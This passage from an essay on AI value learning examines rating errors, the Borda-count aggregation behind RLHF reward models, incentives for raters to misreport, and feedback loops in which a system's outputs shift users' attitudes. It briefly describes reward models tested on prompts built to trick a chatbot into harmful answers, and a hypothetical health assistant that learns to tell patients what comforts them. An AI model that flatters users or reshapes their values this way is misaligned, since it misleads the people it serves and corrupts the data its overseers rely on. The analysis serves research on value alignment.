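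A better procedure would consider more principles. "Serve by need when the difference is large, and otherwise by waiting time" fits all five of Ruth's real judgments and conflicts only with the tap. But if there is no limit on how complicated the principles can be, the procedure can also add an exception for shampoo, so somebody has to decide how simple they should be. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong warned against pushing too hard for simplicity. Very simple preferences reach equilibrium easily, and if people with very different preferences all end up with much the same ones, the process has lost much of what they put in.

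Coherence removes errors when they are few, independent and outweighed by sound judgments on the same subject. Suppose nine of Ruth's ratings bear on a principle and the majority decides.

- If each rating has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about once in 1,100 cases.
- If she gave all nine on one evening, and there is a 10% chance that something about that evening made them all wrong, the majority will be wrong in 10% of cases.
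- If a bad measurement model makes each rating wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong in 73% of cases, and collecting more ratings will make this worse.

A formula that counts angry replies as approval can produce hundreds of errors in the same direction. Ruth's one calm statement that pharmacies should serve methadone patients then conflicts with the other data, so the AI discards it as a mistake when it makes the constructed values coherent.

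The quality of the data also matters when a principle conflicts with public opinion. Awad and colleagues mention a German commission on self-driving cars that prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although research found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. Those survey answers are a stronger reason to revise the principle if they express considered judgments than if people gave them in a few seconds.

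### Hidden context

Even sincere answers can combine in ways that barely reflect what anyone values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, including who is answering, what they take "better" to mean and whether they are thinking clearly. They proved that a reward model trained in the usual way combines answers across hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the other replies.

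Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training settles on scores at which each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

average over replies z of 1/(1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = average over replies z of the share who prefer y to z

The left side increases with r_y, the score of reply y, so a reply that wins more often on average must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited answers and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

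Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets, and five patients compare a blunt reply with a gentle one. Three prefer the blunt reply and two prefer the gentle one, so the blunt reply gets the higher score. The developers then add a clumsy paraphrase of the gentle reply, which all five patients rank just below the original.

| Reply | Beats blunt | Beats gentle | Beats clumsy | Average |
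|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle reply now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and three of the five still prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce many near-copies of an answer. The number of near-copies depends as much on how developers sample and filter replies as on what people prefer.

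One merit of Borda count is that it favours replies that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, although critics say that this rewards blandness. But developers may end up with a different rule without meaning to. Many record only which reply the majority chose in each pair, not the size of the majority. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many pairs they win, so the blunt reply would rank first again with two wins. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) can also change the voting rule. How developers collect labels matters too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. A constructivist should treat each of these as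 a choice about the procedure that needs a defence.

Borda count can also give people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three patients who like the blunt reply understand the rule, they can pretend to prefer the clumsy paraphrase to the original. The gentle reply's average then falls to 40% and the blunt reply wins.

The learned ranking matches the average benefit to users if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with the example of an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention them less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20, the average user gains 3.2, but the comparisons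 show only that 80% would rather see something else. The comparisons would be the same if the poorer students gained only 2, although the average user would then lose 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefits, however many comparisons it has. Street's rule that deeper attitudes take priority needs the kind of information that these comparisons leave out.

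They also tried to detect hidden context in a dataset where some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, one trained on the helpfulness ratings for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%. They then trained a model on both kinds of ratings that gives each reply a range of scores. When they judged replies by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

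A wide range is a useful warning that the ratings conflict, but it doesn't show whether they conflict because people value different things or because many of them weren't paying attention.

### What is left to check against

Realists about value think that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. On their view, further facts about value could in principle correct a value learner's bad data, whereas on a constructivist view only more attitudes could correct it.

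A developer can still correct some wrong inputs. Whether Ruth meant her five-star rating, for example, is an ordinary fact about her, and the developer can ask. Correction is harder if she had no settled attitude, or if different ways of modelling her give different answers. The reader who told Armstrong that no "actual preferences" remain to check against was describing the second problem. That reader held that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under some simplified description, so the person's preferences depend on which model supplies the description.

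Armstrong accepts much of this. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he compares value learning with building an AI to win a game, where the designers can see whether it wins. With values, he says, "there is no ideal outcome to compare with". He still expects researchers to experiment and check the results, but they would have to judge those results by their own values or those of the person concerned, and these values are attitudes too.

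In the essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner tries to do without the missing standard. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what we want once we optimise it. This seems to assume that people have one true set of values, but Steiner denies that they do. The closing essay, *Goodhart*, proposes comparing different sets of inferred values. On this approach, an AI behaves badly if, for example, it models people in a way they disapprove of, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to model them as having preferences. Such comparisons would reveal some errors. A model of Ruth built from her reply counts would differ from one built from her messages about methadone patients, and the AI could ask her which was right. But the comparison would not reveal any error the two models shared.

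As a safeguard, Armstrong ties the constructed values to the person's original values. He imagines a version of himself who wants to be more compassionate and, once he is, wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values rocks as much as humans and removes the humans to protect the mountains. This wouldn't happen if each stage also had to satisfy the original Armstrong. But that requirement would preserve any mistake in the record of what the original Armstrong valued.

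Realists may be no better off in practice. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our values without tracking any independent truth about value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare learning this to finding out that you took a pill designed to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your justification for it. If a sweeping version of the argument succeeds, our judgments are no guide to any facts about value there may be, and an AI trying to learn those facts has little else to learn from. Street used such an argument to support constructivism. If truths about value depend on our attitudes, evolution can't have made us miss them by shaping our attitudes.

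Dale and Saad reply that constructivism doesn't completely protect us from debunking arguments. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give this up after reflecting with full information, including facts about how the belief evolved. If her values are whatever survives such reflection, the belief was mistaken by her own standards. Debunking arguments could also affect whose preferences go into a procedure, for instance by excluding people whose preferences are thoroughly shaped by hostility to outsiders.

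A value learner could use the same test on ratings. If Ruth learns that she chose one kidney patient because his waiting time was at the top of the screen, she will probably withdraw the choice. But she will probably go on loving her mother even after learning that evolution explains why she does. In both cases, her other attitudes determine whether the origin matters. A developer can run this test by telling people what influenced their answers, and it seems to me the best test available to a constructivist. However, it depends on the person's other attitudes being their own.

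### When outputs become inputs

An AI system can change the attitudes it is supposed to learn. Awad and colleagues expect humans and machines to shape each other's moral behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues describe human values as changing over time and partly formed by the act of asking about them. They suggest, for example, that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting at the time instead of what helps them in the long run. After a year, patients might expect comfort and rate anything else lower.

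Suppose people rate the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10 on average, but bad data lead a system to estimate it at 7. The system's advice reflects this estimate, and within a month people's average rating moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 5.4. The developers then collect new, accurate data and update the estimate to 5.4. The estimate now matches users' average rating, so comparing it with current data would not reveal the earlier error.

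If the measurement model always reads 2 points too high, the new estimate will be 7.4 and people will move to 5.8. They will keep moving up by 0.4 a month and reach 9.8 after a year. Real people would probably resist long before that, and the one-fifth rate is invented. But any steady pull towards the system's estimate would move them in the same direction.

A Humean has to decide whether 5.4 is now correct. If people really hold the new attitude, it is part of their standpoint, and the procedure has to start from it. A realist can object that tradition is no more important than before, but a Humean can object only if the people would reject the change once they knew how it came about. Some probably would, while others would say they had finally understood why tradition matters.

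Developers can at least detect the change by keeping the first round of data and continuing to survey people who don't use the system. Such people will become harder to find as these systems spread, and they may differ from users in other ways, such as in their views on tradition.
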